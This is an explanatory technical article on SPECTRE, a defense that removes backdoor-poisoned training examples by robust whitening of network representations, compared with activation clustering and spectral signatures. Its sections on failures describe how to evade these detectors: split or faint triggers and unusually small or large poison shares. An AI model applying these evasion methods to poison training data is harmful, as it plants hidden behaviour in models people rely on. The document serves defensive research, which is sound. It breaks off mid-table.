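# SPECTRE: removing backdoor training examples with robust whitening, and how well it has held up

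## What problem was SPECTRE built to solve?

SPECTRE (Spectral Poison Excision Through Robust Estimation) is a method for finding and deleting tampered examples in a neural network's training data. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) proposed it as a defense against backdoor attacks, in which someone alters part of the training data so that the trained model behaves normally except when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. SPECTRE follows the same general plan as two defenses from 2018, which searched for such examples in the network's internal activity, but it uses different statistical methods.

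### How a backdoor attack works

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small color photographs with 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants a network trained on it to classify trucks as deer, the target class of the attack. The attacker takes some truck photographs, paints a small patch in the same spot on each, labels them "deer" and adds them to the training set. The trained network still learns what deer look like from the 5,000 correctly labeled deer images, but it also learns to associate the patch with deer because every patched image has that label. When the network is used, it still recognizes ordinary trucks but classifies trucks with the patch as deer.

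The patch can be a single pixel. Hayase and colleagues included 250 images with such a patch in the training data, and the resulting network classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 89% of the images carrying the pixel to the target class.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*, where they trained a street-sign classifier to read a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Their attacker was a dishonest contractor who trained the whole model. Later work, including SPECTRE, assumes a weaker attacker who can only alter the training data. An attacker can realistically get that access. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a finding by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired domains that the dataset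 still linked to.

A person who looks at mislabeled truck images will notice the wrong labels. Clean-label attacks avoid this by poisoning only images whose labels look correct.

### What the defender has and lacks

SPECTRE adopted the threat model in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The attacker knows the network's architecture and the training method, but the defender runs the training. The defender therefore has the full training set, including the poisoned examples, and can train a network on it, inspect that network, delete suspicious examples and train again from scratch.

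The defender knows almost nothing about the attack. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, describe a defender who does not know the trigger, the target class, the type of attack, the amount of poison, or even whether there is any. Testing the model on held-out data does not reveal the attack, because the model does well on it. Not knowing the amount of poison matters because spectral signatures and SPECTRE both take an estimate of it as an input. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, call this impractical, since a defender is unlikely to know the amount in advance.

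Many defenses also require a small set of examples that someone has verified as clean. Yang and colleagues use 30 per class. SPECTRE needs none. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes this setting as the most practical but exceptionally difficult. A study cited by Han and colleagues gives a decent reason to do without a trusted set. In it, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images that kept their original labels, and five defenses built on a trusted set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

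### Why defenders look inside the network

When an image passes through a network, each layer produces a vector of numbers, the activations of its units. The vector from one hidden layer is the image's representation. In the CIFAR-10 network that Hayase and colleagues used, this vector has 4,096 entries.

Poisoned examples are easier to find in a network's internal representations than in the pixels. A patch of a few pixels changes a photograph far less than ordinary photographs of deer differ from one another. But the patch predicts the label perfectly, so training pushes the network to amplify it, and by the later layers it can account for a large part of the difference between images. Tran and colleagues tried their method on the raw images and found the signal too weak to detect.

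*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) explains the same idea in terms of why the network assigns a label. The network labels a clean deer image "deer" because it detects deer features, but it labels a patched truck "deer" because it detects truck features and the patch. The two images therefore produce different activations even though they get the same label.

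Defenders search one class at a time because all the poisoned examples carry the target label. The "deer" class contains a large group of real deer and a small group of patched trucks. In the dataset as a whole, the ordinary differences among ships, frogs and horses would hide the difference between these two groups.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Chen and colleagues looked for the two populations directly. Their method, activation clustering, takes the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image, compresses each vector to ten numbers, and runs k-means clustering with two clusters on each class separately. K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide if either one is bad. Chen and colleagues offered three tests for this:

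- Retrain without the suspect cluster and let the new model classify it. Honest images mostly get their own label back, while patched trucks come out as trucks.
- Compare sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, at worst 70 to 30, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- Measure how well two clusters fit the class at all, using a standard index called the silhouette score. Poisoned classes usually scored higher.

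They judged the retraining test the most reliable, though it also takes the most computation. When 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs or movie reviews. However, poison made up at least 10% of the class in all these experiments.

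Tran and colleagues proposed spectral signatures in the same month. They gave each example a score and did no clustering. For one class with n examples, write hᵢ for the representation of example i and h̄ for the average representation of the class. Subtract h̄ from every hᵢ, and find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the centered representations vary most. (This is the top singular vector of the centered data, or equivalently the first principal component.) The score of example i is its squared projection on that direction:

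τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

This should work because a group of poisoned examples far from the rest increases the class's variance in that direction. If the increase is large enough, v points roughly from the clean examples to the poisoned ones, and the poisoned ones score high. The defender sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, deletes 1.5 times that many of the highest-scoring examples in each class, and retrains. The extra half allows for clean examples that rank among the poisoned ones.

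Tran and colleagues also proved that the score separates the clean and poisoned examples if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. The guarantee therefore requires a larger distance when a smaller share of the class is poisoned.

The tests on CIFAR-10 used 250 or 500 poisoned images aimed at one class. In most runs, the method removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained without poisoned images.

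### Two meanings of "poison rate"

Suppose an attacker adds 500 patched truck images to the 5,000 images in the deer class. The poisoned images are then 9.1% of the 5,500 images in that class and 1.0% of the 50,500 images in the dataset. One paper may describe this attack as 9% poisoning and another as 1%, and both are right. Hayase and colleagues use a third figure, 10%, which is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean images in the target class.

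Many attacks relabel images already in the dataset, and Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, gives the conversion for that case. If p is the poisoned share of the whole dataset and q is the share that belonged to the target class beforehand, then the poisoned share of the class afterwards is

p / (q + p)

Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the dataset, so adding poisoned examples equal to 1% of the dataset to one class makes 9.1% of that class poisoned, and adding 10% makes half of it poisoned. With a hundred equal classes, adding 1% is enough to make half of the target class poisoned.

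These methods examine one class at a time, so whether they work depends on the poison's share of the target class rather than of the whole dataset. Too much poison can defeat them as well as too little. Tamang poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 patch, and the trigger then worked 97.2% of the time. Activation clustering flagged nothing in any of five runs, probably because Tamang's version ignored any cluster holding more than 35% of its class. The spectral score did little better than chance at ranking poisoned images above clean ones. Tamang doesn't explain the spectral score's failure, but it may follow from the formula. When half of a class is poison, the class average lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both are equally far from it. On a two-class set of chest X-rays, the same 10% of the dataset made up only 28% of the target class, and activation clustering caught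 nearly all the poison.

### How to judge a defense

The true positive rate is the share of poisoned examples that the defense flags for deletion, and the false positive rate is the share of clean examples it flags. Suppose a defender who knows that deer is the target class deletes 750 images from it, 1.5 times the 500 poisoned ones, and catches all 500. The true positive rate is 100%. The other 250 deleted images are clean, so the false positive rate is 5% within the class, or 0.5% across the dataset. A defender who does not know the target class and deletes 750 images from each of the ten classes also catches all 500 but loses 7,000 clean images, or 14%.

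The other two measures describe the retrained model. Attack success rate is how often the model assigns a test image from another class to the target class when the trigger is added. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on ordinary test images. Even a network trained on clean data makes mistakes, so zero is not always the right benchmark for attack success. In one of Tran and colleagues' setups, such a network assigned 8% of the triggered images to the target class.

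A defense needs to do well on both pairs of measures. Deleting most of the dataset would stop nearly any attack, but Han and colleagues report that a rival method that suppressed backdoors in roughly this way pushed the model's accuracy below 50%. A high true positive rate doesn't guarantee that the attack fails, because the remaining poison may still be enough to plant the backdoor. Le and colleagues, working with models of program code, found only a weak correlation between the share of poison removed and the attack success rate after retraining.

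### Where the earlier methods failed

In the 2018 papers, Chen and colleagues tested no less than 10% poison in a class, and Tran and colleagues tested no fewer than 250 poisoned images in a class of 5,000. Hayase and colleagues tested smaller amounts, using trucks labeled as deer and a one-pixel trigger. They gave both older defenses the number of poisoned images, and they also gave activation clustering the identity of the cluster, out of its two, that held the larger share of poison.

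| Poisoned images added | Share of target class | Attack success, no defense | Poison removed by spectral signatures | Attack success afterwards | Poison removed by activation clustering | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 375 | 82% |
| 250 | 4.8% | 89% | 103 | 88% | 54 | 90% |
| 125 | 2.4% | 63% | 0 | 83% | 11 | 84% |
| 62 | 1.2% | 33% | 0 | 52% | 2 | 30% |

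With 500 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed all but 29, too few for the backdoor to work. With 250, it removed less than half, and the attack worked as well as before. With 125, it removed none, and the retrained model was more vulnerable than the undefended one. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the clean images it had deleted instead. The attack itself stops working only at around 60 poisoned images. Between that point and the few hundred images that spectral signatures needs, an attacker could plant a working backdoor that the defense would miss.

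The result for 250 poisoned images looks worse than those of Tran and colleagues, who often removed all the poison at that number. They used other pairs of classes and other triggers, so the point at which spectral signatures fail seems to depend on the attack as well as on the number of poisoned images. Activation clustering did not stop the attack in any row. It caught fewer poisoned images than spectral signatures at 500 and 250, and only 11 and 2 at the two smaller sizes, where spectral signatures caught none. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also notes that clustering separates clean and poisoned images poorly when the trigger on CIFAR-10 is a single pixel.

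Spectral signatures can also miss a large number of poisoned images if each leaves only a faint trace. Hayase and colleagues split 500 poisoned truck images into two groups, marked each group with a different pixel, and used both pixels together at test time. Spectral signatures removed 172 of the 500, and the attack still succeeded 91% of the time. When the trigger was a faint striped pattern, the defense removed 19 of 500. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) had already tested spectral signatures on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The test specified which class to search and let the defense flag 135 of 800 images, 100 of which were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images.

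Hayase and colleagues traced the failures in their own tests to the direction v. When the clean images in a class already vary a great deal, v follows that variation, and the poison lies along a direction with less variation, which the score does not measure.

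## Why does whitening expose poison that spectral signatures misses?

SPECTRE whitens a class before scoring its examples so that the class's natural variation doesn't hide the poison. Whitening is a linear rescaling that gives data a variance of 1 in every direction. SPECTRE chooses the rescaling so that the clean examples, rather than the whole class, have this variance. Natural variation is then equal in every direction, so the variance that the poison adds stands out.

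### How poison changes the variance of a class

Suppose poisoned examples make up a share ε of a class, and their average representation differs from the clean average by a vector d, the shift. Assume for now that the clean and poisoned representations have the same covariance matrix S. Within each group, the variance along a unit vector u is then uᵀSu.

The class average lies between the two group averages. It is εd away from the clean average and (1 − ε)d away from the poisoned one. Along u, the clean group's offset adds (1 − ε)ε²(d·u)² to the variance of the class, and the poisoned group's offset adds ε(1 − ε)²(d·u)². Together they add ε(1 − ε)(d·u)². This holds for every direction, so the covariance of the whole class is

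S + ε(1 − ε)ddᵀ

Tran and colleagues derived this formula in their proof for spectral signatures. In their version, the two groups can have different covariances, and the first term is the weighted average of the two.

The second term is largest along d, but spectral signatures scores examples along the top principal direction, which depends on the sum of both terms. If clean examples vary a great deal in some other direction, that direction remains the top one. The poison's term is also small. At 5% poison, ε(1 − ε) is 0.0475, so the poison adds less than a twentieth of the squared shift to the variance. At 1%, it adds about a hundredth. Spectral signatures can therefore miss the poison as the number of poisoned images falls, even if each image lies as far from the clean ones as before.

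In the tests where spectral signatures worked, the poison's term was large. Tran and colleagues measured the largest singular value of the representations, which reflects the spread along the top principal direction. Mislabeled planes raised it from 1,194 to 1,613 in the bird class, and mislabeled cars raised it from 1,017 to 1,884 in the cat class. When they merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the natural variation, the method still removed every poisoned car image. Extra variation among clean examples doesn't stop the method from working as long as the poison adds more.

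### A two-dimensional example

Suppose each representation has only two numbers. Among clean examples, they are uncorrelated, with variance 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The attack poisons 5% of the class, shifting the second number by 6 in those examples. That shift is six standard deviations of the clean examples, so a plot of the second number alone would show two separate groups.

The poison adds 0.0475 × 36 = 1.71 to the variance along the second direction, raising it from 1 to 2.71. The variance along the first direction is still 100, so spectral signatures scores examples along that direction, where poisoned and clean examples look the same. In a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned examples, deleting the 375 highest scorers would remove about 19 of the poisoned ones, no better than deleting at random. The shift would have to be about 46 rather than 6 before the second direction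 had the larger variance.

Whitening with the clean covariance divides the first number by its standard deviation, 10, and the second by 1. The variances are now 1 and 2.71, so the second direction has the larger variance. If the clean and poisoned examples each follow a normal distribution, deleting the 375 examples with the highest scores along that direction removes practically all 250 poisoned ones.

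When the numbers are correlated, whitening multiplies each centered representation by the matrix S^(−1/2). The shift becomes d̃ = S^(−1/2)d, and the covariance of the class becomes

I + ε(1 − ε)d̃d̃ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, with variance 1 in every direction. With exact knowledge of S and unlimited data, any shift at all would now determine the top direction. In a real sample the measured variances fluctuate around 1, and a faint shift can still get lost among them.

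The length of d̃ is the size of the shift measured in clean standard deviations, which whitening cannot increase. In the example, a shift of 6 along the first direction would be only 0.6 standard deviations. It would raise the whitened variance from 1 to 1.017, and the two groups would overlap almost completely. Whitening helps when the poison lies in a direction where clean examples hardly vary, and Hayase and colleagues report that this is common in real data.

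Scoring examples along several top directions at once, without whitening, is simpler but would fail in the two-dimensional example. The sum of both squared projections averages about 101 for clean examples, with a standard deviation of 141, and poisoned examples score only about 32 higher, because variation along the first direction still obscures the difference along the second. Le and colleagues describe a widely used version of this method for models of program code that uses the top ten directions. They tried between 1 and 50 and found no configuration that was best against every attack.

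### Why the covariance estimate has to be robust

The defender does not know which examples are clean and so cannot calculate S directly. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class instead, poison included, would remove the excess variance that reveals the poison. In the example, this matrix has variances of 100 and 2.71, and whitening with it makes both exactly 1. It also reduces the squared shift from 36 to 36/2.71, or about 13.3.

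| Rescaling | Variance in direction 1 | Variance in direction 2 | Squared shift | Leading direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.71 | 36 | 1 |
| Clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 | 36 | 2 |
| Contaminated covariance | 1 | 1 | 13.3 | Neither |

A larger shift between the poison and the clean data hardly helps a defender who whitens with the contaminated covariance. If D² is the squared shift after whitening with the clean covariance, and ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned, whitening with the contaminated covariance reduces the squared shift to D²/(1 + ε(1 − ε)D²). At 5% poison, this is at most about 21, however far the poison lies from the clean data.

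The two groups are still six clean standard deviations apart, because the rescaling shrinks the shift and the clean spread in that direction by the same factor. But principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, can no longer distinguish that direction from the others. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) addresses this case by extending PCA to find the directions that separate the groups.

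The defender could instead whiten the data and score each example by its distance from the center (the Mahalanobis distance). In two dimensions, this would work even with the contaminated covariance. But in 100 dimensions, a clean example's squared distance averages about 99, with a standard deviation of 14, and the poison adds only about 12. This may explain why ordinary whitening helped only somewhat in Hayase and colleagues' tests. Of 250 poisoned truck images with a one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE caught 131 with no whitening, 203 with the ordinary covariance and 249 with the robust one.

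Statisticians call the underlying problem masking, which happens when outliers distort the estimates used to detect them. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) illustrates it with two measurements on a set of wines. Mahalanobis distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance flagged three mild outliers, while distances based on robust estimates clearly exposed eight. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) points out that standard PCA doesn't protect against masking either.

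SPECTRE uses the robust estimator from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017). The estimator repeatedly discards points that lie further out than clean data should. If an adversary replaces a share ε of a large enough sample from a normal distribution with arbitrary points, the estimator's relative error is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε), or 0.15 times the constant at 5% corruption. This bound holds wherever the attacker places the poison. The ordinary covariance in the example has a relative error of 1.71, which grows with the square of the shift, so an attacker can make it as large as they like.

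*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case where the defense fails both without whitening and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance. Clean data vary widely in every direction except one, and all the poison sits at a single point along that one. Without whitening, the direction of greatest variance is almost perpendicular to the one that separates the poison, so the poison scores near the middle of the clean data. The defense then deletes clean examples, which raises the share of poison. Spectral signatures had failed in the same way against 125 poisoned trucks. After whitening with the ordinary covariance, every direction has the same variance, so the defense can only pick one arbitrarily, and in high dimensions a random direction is very unlikely to point toward the poison.

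### What the data must look like

The argument depends on the shift d. If d is zero, the second term of the covariance vanishes, and only a difference in spread could reveal the poison. An attacker who knows this can try to remove the shift. The shift can also be weak without any such effort. For some pairs of classes, none of the three defenses that Hayase and colleagues compared worked well. They suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they examined.

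Assuming that the two groups have equal spread is a simplification. With 500 poisoned truck images and a one-pixel trigger, the poisoned representations varied widely in many directions. Even after robust whitening, the direction of greatest variance was 35.7° away from the line between the two groups' averages. SPECTRE's outlier score therefore uses several directions instead of one.

Clean data must also lack heavy tails, meaning that extreme values must be about as rare as in a normal distribution. The estimator identifies corruption by extreme values, so it may discard unusual but genuine deer images along with the poison. It would then underestimate the clean variance in the direction where those images are extreme, and whitening would stretch that direction too far, creating excess variance where there is no poison. Hayase and colleagues warn that some lower-variance directions in real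 representations do have heavy tails and can distort the estimate.

Finally, poison must be a minority of the class. The term ε(1 − ε) has the same value when ε is 5% as when it is 95%, so the covariance formula doesn't identify which group is clean. The robust estimator fits the majority. If most of the "deer" class were patched trucks, it would estimate the spread of the trucks, and the real deer would appear as outliers. The theoretical guarantees apply only when ε is small, so they require more than a bare majority of clean examples.

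### Proofs and plots

Hayase and colleagues did not prove that SPECTRE removes poison. The theorem they relied on, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, covers only the estimation step and requires far more data than they had. For k dimensions and a poisoned fraction ε, it requires on the order of k²/ε² examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is about 6.7 billion examples for the full 4,096-number representation with 5% poison. SPECTRE compresses the representations first, but even 20 dimensions would require about 160,000 examples, and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. The theorem makes the estimator a sensible choice but doesn't guarantee that it works with so few examples.

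SPECTRE supports its assumptions about representations with plots of pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. One plot shows an attack in which 250 poisoned images each carried one of two trigger pixels. The poisoned images were indistinguishable from the clean ones along the top two principal directions, but they separated in another plane where the data varied less, as expected from the argument.

The researchers also tested the estimator more directly, in plots with 500 poisoned images that each carried one of three pixels. They knew which images were clean, so they could compare whitening with the true clean covariance to whitening with the robust estimate. The poisoned images were hidden among the clean ones before whitening and separated from them after whitening with either covariance. In a two-pixel attack of the same size, even whitening with the true clean covariance left the poisoned images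 split into several clusters, which weakened the signal. These plots show that the assumed pattern occurs in the attacks examined, but not that every successful backdoor produces it.

Wang and colleagues gave a proof a year later in their work on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. They describe their theorem as the first theoretical justification for defenses based on robust covariance, including outside federated learning. It assumes that clean and poisoned representations both follow normal distributions and that the poison has strictly less spread than the clean data in every direction. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the equal spreads assumed in the derivation above or the widely scattered poison that Hayase and colleagues found in their one-pixel test.

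Under these conditions, the proof first shows that the top direction after robust whitening lines up with the shift, and that the alignment gets closer as the shift grows. It then bounds the number of poisoned examples that score too low to be deleted. If the shift is large enough, the poisoned share falls from ε to a constant times ε³, so a share of 5% would become 0.0125% times the constant. With a still larger shift, the ε³ can be replaced by any higher power of ε.

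The required shift also depends much less on the amount of poison. When the poison falls from 5% to 1%, the spectral signatures guarantee requires a squared shift five times as large. In the theorem by Wang and colleagues, the required squared shift, measured in clean standard deviations, grows roughly with log(1/ε), which rises only from 3.0 to 4.6. Part of this improvement comes from assuming normal distributions, which is a stronger assumption than the bounded variances that Tran and colleagues assumed. The theorem also needs even more data than the estimator alone, on the order of k²/ε³ examples, or about 3.2 million for 20 dimensions and 5% poison.

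## How does SPECTRE score examples and decide which to delete?

SPECTRE whitens the representations of one class using a robust estimate of their covariance, which is the most involved step. It then scores every example in the class, deletes a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones and retrains on the remaining data.

### The algorithm

Before taking the steps below, the defender chooses a class to search and a number of dimensions k, and estimates how many examples are poisoned.

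1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Run each example of the class through the network and record a hidden layer's activations as its representation hᵢ. In the pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, the network was a 32-layer ResNet, which consists of 15 blocks of layers, and the representation was the output of the second-to-last block. That block has 64 filters, each producing an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 4,096 numbers.
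3. Subtract the class average h̄, find the k perpendicular directions along which the class varies most, and keep only the coordinates along them. If those directions are the columns of a matrix U, the shortened representation is gᵢ = Uᵀ(hᵢ − h̄).
4. Estimate the mean μ̂ and covariance Ŝ of the clean gᵢ with a robust estimator.
5. Whiten: xᵢ = Ŝ^(−1/2)(gᵢ − μ̂).
6. Calculate the covariance C of all the whitened examples, and from it the weight matrix Q = exp(α(C − I)/(‖C‖ − 1)), where ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction and α is a constant that Hayase and colleagues set to 4. The score of example i is τᵢ = xᵢᵀQxᵢ / Tr(Q), where Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries.
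7. Delete the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the estimated number of poisoned ones.
8. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining data.

The projection, the robust whitening and the score are new. The other steps are the same as in spectral signatures.

### Estimating the clean covariance by filtering

Variance alone does not show whether a class is contaminated. In the two-dimensional example above, poison raised the variance of the second number from 1 to 2.71, but a clean class could also have a variance of 2.71. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use fourth powers. If data follow a normal distribution with variance v, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is 3v². A small, distant group raises this average much more than it raises the variance, so it pushes the average above 3v².

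The covariance filter requires the clean data to have mean zero, but the defender does not know the clean mean. The estimator therefore splits the class into two halves, pairs each example in one half with an example in the other, and divides the difference between them by √2. For two clean examples, the result has mean zero and the clean covariance. Pairing halves the number of data points and almost doubles the rate of contamination. With 5% poison, 9.5% of the pairs contain exactly one poisoned example.

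In the two-dimensional example, those pairs lie about 4.2 on either side of zero along the second direction. The variance along that direction is again 2.71. A normal distribution with that variance would have an average fourth power of 22, but the actual average is 44.

Real poison may lie in any direction or combination of directions, so the filter searches over all of them at once:

- Calculate the covariance of the current pairs, and discard any pair that lies implausibly far out by that measure.
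- Consider every quadratic function of the coordinates (a weighted sum of their squares and products, minus a constant), scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 if the data were normal with the current covariance. Find the one whose variance on the actual data is largest. The variance of a quadratic function depends on fourth powers of the data.
- If that variance is at most 1 plus a constant times ε log²(1/ε), stop and return the current covariance.
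- Otherwise, look for a cutoff beyond which there are more pairs than clean data could plausibly produce. Discard every pair beyond it and start again.

For the squared second number in the example, the variance is 2.5 instead of 1. Once the filter removed enough of the contaminated pairs, both the variance and the fourth power would be close to their clean values.

Estimating the mean is easier because the estimator first whitens the original examples with the covariance it has just found, after which clean data should have a variance of about 1 in every direction. It then looks for a direction with higher variance, discards the examples that lie too far out along it, and repeats until it finds no such direction.

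These discards affect only the estimates, and all the examples stay in the training set until step 7. The covariance filter could not identify which examples to delete, because it discards pairs and one member of a bad pair is usually clean.

The cutoffs needed for the mathematical proof are too cautious for practical use. In the covariance filter, the cutoff is always at least 10 ln(1/ε), which is 30 when 5% of the data is poisoned. A contaminated pair in the example lies only about 5 from the median of the quadratic function, so the filter would detect the excess variance but discard nothing. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that a direct implementation of the earlier theory removed no outliers in many realistic cases. They replaced the fixed cutoff with one that the program adjusts until a pass discards between 0.5 and 1.5 times the assumed share of corrupted points, which greatly improved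 accuracy in their experiments.

### What the estimator guarantees

In full, the error bound mentioned earlier is that, for normally distributed clean data with covariance S and with probability at least 9/10,

‖I − S^(−1/2) Ŝ S^(−1/2)‖ ≤ constant × ε log(1/ε)

The matrix S^(−1/2) Ŝ S^(−1/2) is the estimate Ŝ after whitening with the true covariance S, so it equals I when the estimate is perfect. The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Bounding it limits the error in every direction at once, and the bound does not grow with the number of dimensions. The error in the mean, measured in clean standard deviations, is at most a constant times ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.09 times the constant at 5% poison.

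In practice, the estimator can do well with far fewer examples than the k²/ε² in the theorem. Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 5% corruption and between 10 and 100 dimensions, using 200 examples per dimension. For 100 dimensions that is 20,000 examples, while k²/ε² gives 4 million. In the higher dimensions, the estimate's error was about 0.0001 larger than that of the ordinary covariance of the uncorrupted examples alone. At the same ratio, a class of 5,000 images would be enough for about 25 dimensions.

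The clean part of that artificial data was exactly normal, though, unlike representations. A test on genetic data from 1,387 Europeans is closer to SPECTRE's situation. Plotting the data's two main directions of variation produces a rough map of Europe, which a small amount of added noise destroys. Filtering in 20 dimensions restored the map, but it also discarded some genuine records, particularly of people from Eastern Europe and Turkey. Only four people came from Turkey, too few for the filter to distinguish them from corruption. SPECTRE could discard unusual but genuine deer photographs for the same reason.

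### Why SPECTRE first reduces the number of dimensions

All 4,096 dimensions would be too many for the estimator even if its sample requirement were very loose. A class of 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images gives 2,625 pairs, which cannot span 4,096 dimensions. Their variance would be zero in many directions, so whitening would require dividing by zero. The search over quadratic functions would also involve a matrix with 4,096⁴ entries, or about 280 trillion, compared with 100 million for 100 dimensions. Diakonikolas and colleagues stopped their covariance tests at 100 dimensions because their machines did not have enough memory.

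SPECTRE chooses the k directions with the greatest variance in the contaminated class. It therefore has a milder form of the weakness in spectral signatures, because it fails if the poison's direction is not among the top k. In the two-dimensional example, setting k to 1 would remove the second number, and whitening could not recover it. More often, the projection will keep part of the shift between clean and poisoned examples and lose the rest. The poisoned examples add variance along the poison's direction, which helps that direction rank among the top k, so the risk of losing it is greatest when there are few poisoned examples or when each one differs only slightly from the clean ones.

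A large k avoids this problem but makes the estimate worse, because there is less data per dimension and clean examples are more likely to have heavy tails in the extra directions. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k and chooses among them automatically.

In principle, the projection has two other flaws. The poisoned examples influence which directions it keeps, and it can overfit because it learns those directions from the same examples it projects. Hayase and colleagues considered using robust principal component analysis to address the first flaw. For the second, they considered splitting the class in two and projecting each half onto directions learned from the other. Neither change improved the results in practice.

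### The QUE score

Two obvious scores for a whitened example are its squared length, |xᵢ|², which counts every direction equally, and its squared projection on the direction v of greatest variance, (xᵢ·v)², which uses only v.

The quantum entropy score, or QUE score, lies between them. It comes from Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, who wanted to catch outliers that differ from the bulk of the data in several ways at once. Take the k perpendicular directions v₁, …, vₖ in which the covariance matrix is diagonal, and let λⱼ be the variance along vⱼ. The method gives each direction a weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1, and chooses them to maximize

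α Σ wⱼλⱼ − Σ wⱼ log wⱼ

The first sum is largest when all the weight is on the direction with the greatest variance, and the second part, the entropy of the weights, is largest when they are all equal. The constant α sets the balance between the two, and the optimal wⱼ is proportional to e^(αλⱼ). The full problem optimizes over matrices instead of lists of weights and uses the entropy formula from quantum mechanics, which explains the name. An example's score is the weighted sum of its squared projections, Σ wⱼ(xᵢ·vⱼ)².

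SPECTRE's matrix Q gives direction j a weight proportional to

e^(α(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1))

where λ₁ is the largest variance. With α = 0, every weight is 1, so Q is the identity matrix and the score is |xᵢ|²/k, the squared length apart from a constant factor. As α grows, the weight of the top direction comes to dwarf all the others, and after division by Tr(Q) the score approaches (xᵢ·v)².

Dong and colleagues used a slightly different exponent in their experiments, αλⱼ/λ₁. SPECTRE subtracts 1 from λⱼ, which doesn't change the score because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, and that factor cancels. SPECTRE also divides by λ₁ − 1 instead of λ₁, which does change the score. As a result, the top direction always gets e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of a direction with a variance of exactly 1. With Dong and colleagues' exponent, this ratio depends on how much the top variance stands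 out. For a shift of 6 clean standard deviations, it is about 12 when 5% of the class is poisoned, but only about 3 when 1% is.

SPECTRE's version therefore still concentrates on the suspicious direction when there is little poison. It does the same in a clean class, where the top direction stands out only because of chance or heavy tails, so a high score relative to the rest of the class is not in itself evidence of poison.

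### An example with 50 dimensions

Suppose k is 50 and the whitening is perfect, so clean examples have variance 1 in every direction. Poisoned examples make up 5% of the class and have the same spread, but are shifted 6 units along one direction. The variance of the whole class is then 2.71 in that direction and 1 in the other 49. With α = 4, Q gives the poisoned direction a weight of 54.6 and each of the others a weight of 1, so Tr(Q) is 103.6. The poisoned direction receives 53% of the total weight, compared with 2% if all 50 directions counted equally.

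| Score | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | Poisoned average | Gap in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length (α = 0) | 50 | 10 | 86 | 3.6 |
| QUE score (α = 4) | 1.0 | 0.75 | 20.0 | 25 |
| Squared projection on the top direction | 1.0 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 25 |

The poison adds 36 to the squared length on average. But the squared length also includes random variation from 49 directions that contain no poison, which makes the clean scores vary by 10. The QUE score suppresses most of that variation. If the clean and poisoned examples are both normally distributed, and 250 of the class's 5,000 examples are poisoned, deleting the 375 with the greatest squared length would remove about 213 of the poisoned ones. Deleting the 375 with the highest QUE scores would remove nearly all of them.

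In a real sample of 5,000 examples in 50 dimensions, the measured variances of the clean directions would range from roughly 0.8 to 1.2 by chance. The clean direction with the largest variance would get a weight of about 1.6, still far below 54.6.

### Poison spread over several directions

In that example, the top direction alone works as well as the QUE score because all the poison lies along it. Suppose instead that the attacker uses two triggers, which shift the representations in perpendicular directions. One group of poisoned examples makes up 3% of the class and the other 2%, and each lies 6 units from the clean examples. The two largest variances are 2.05 and 1.70, and the top direction points almost exactly toward the larger group. Q gives these two directions weights of 54.6 and 14.7, and it gives each of the remaining 48 a weight of 1.

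| Score | Gap for the larger group (clean standard deviations) | Gap for the smaller group | Poison removed, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length | 3.6 | 3.6 | about 213 |
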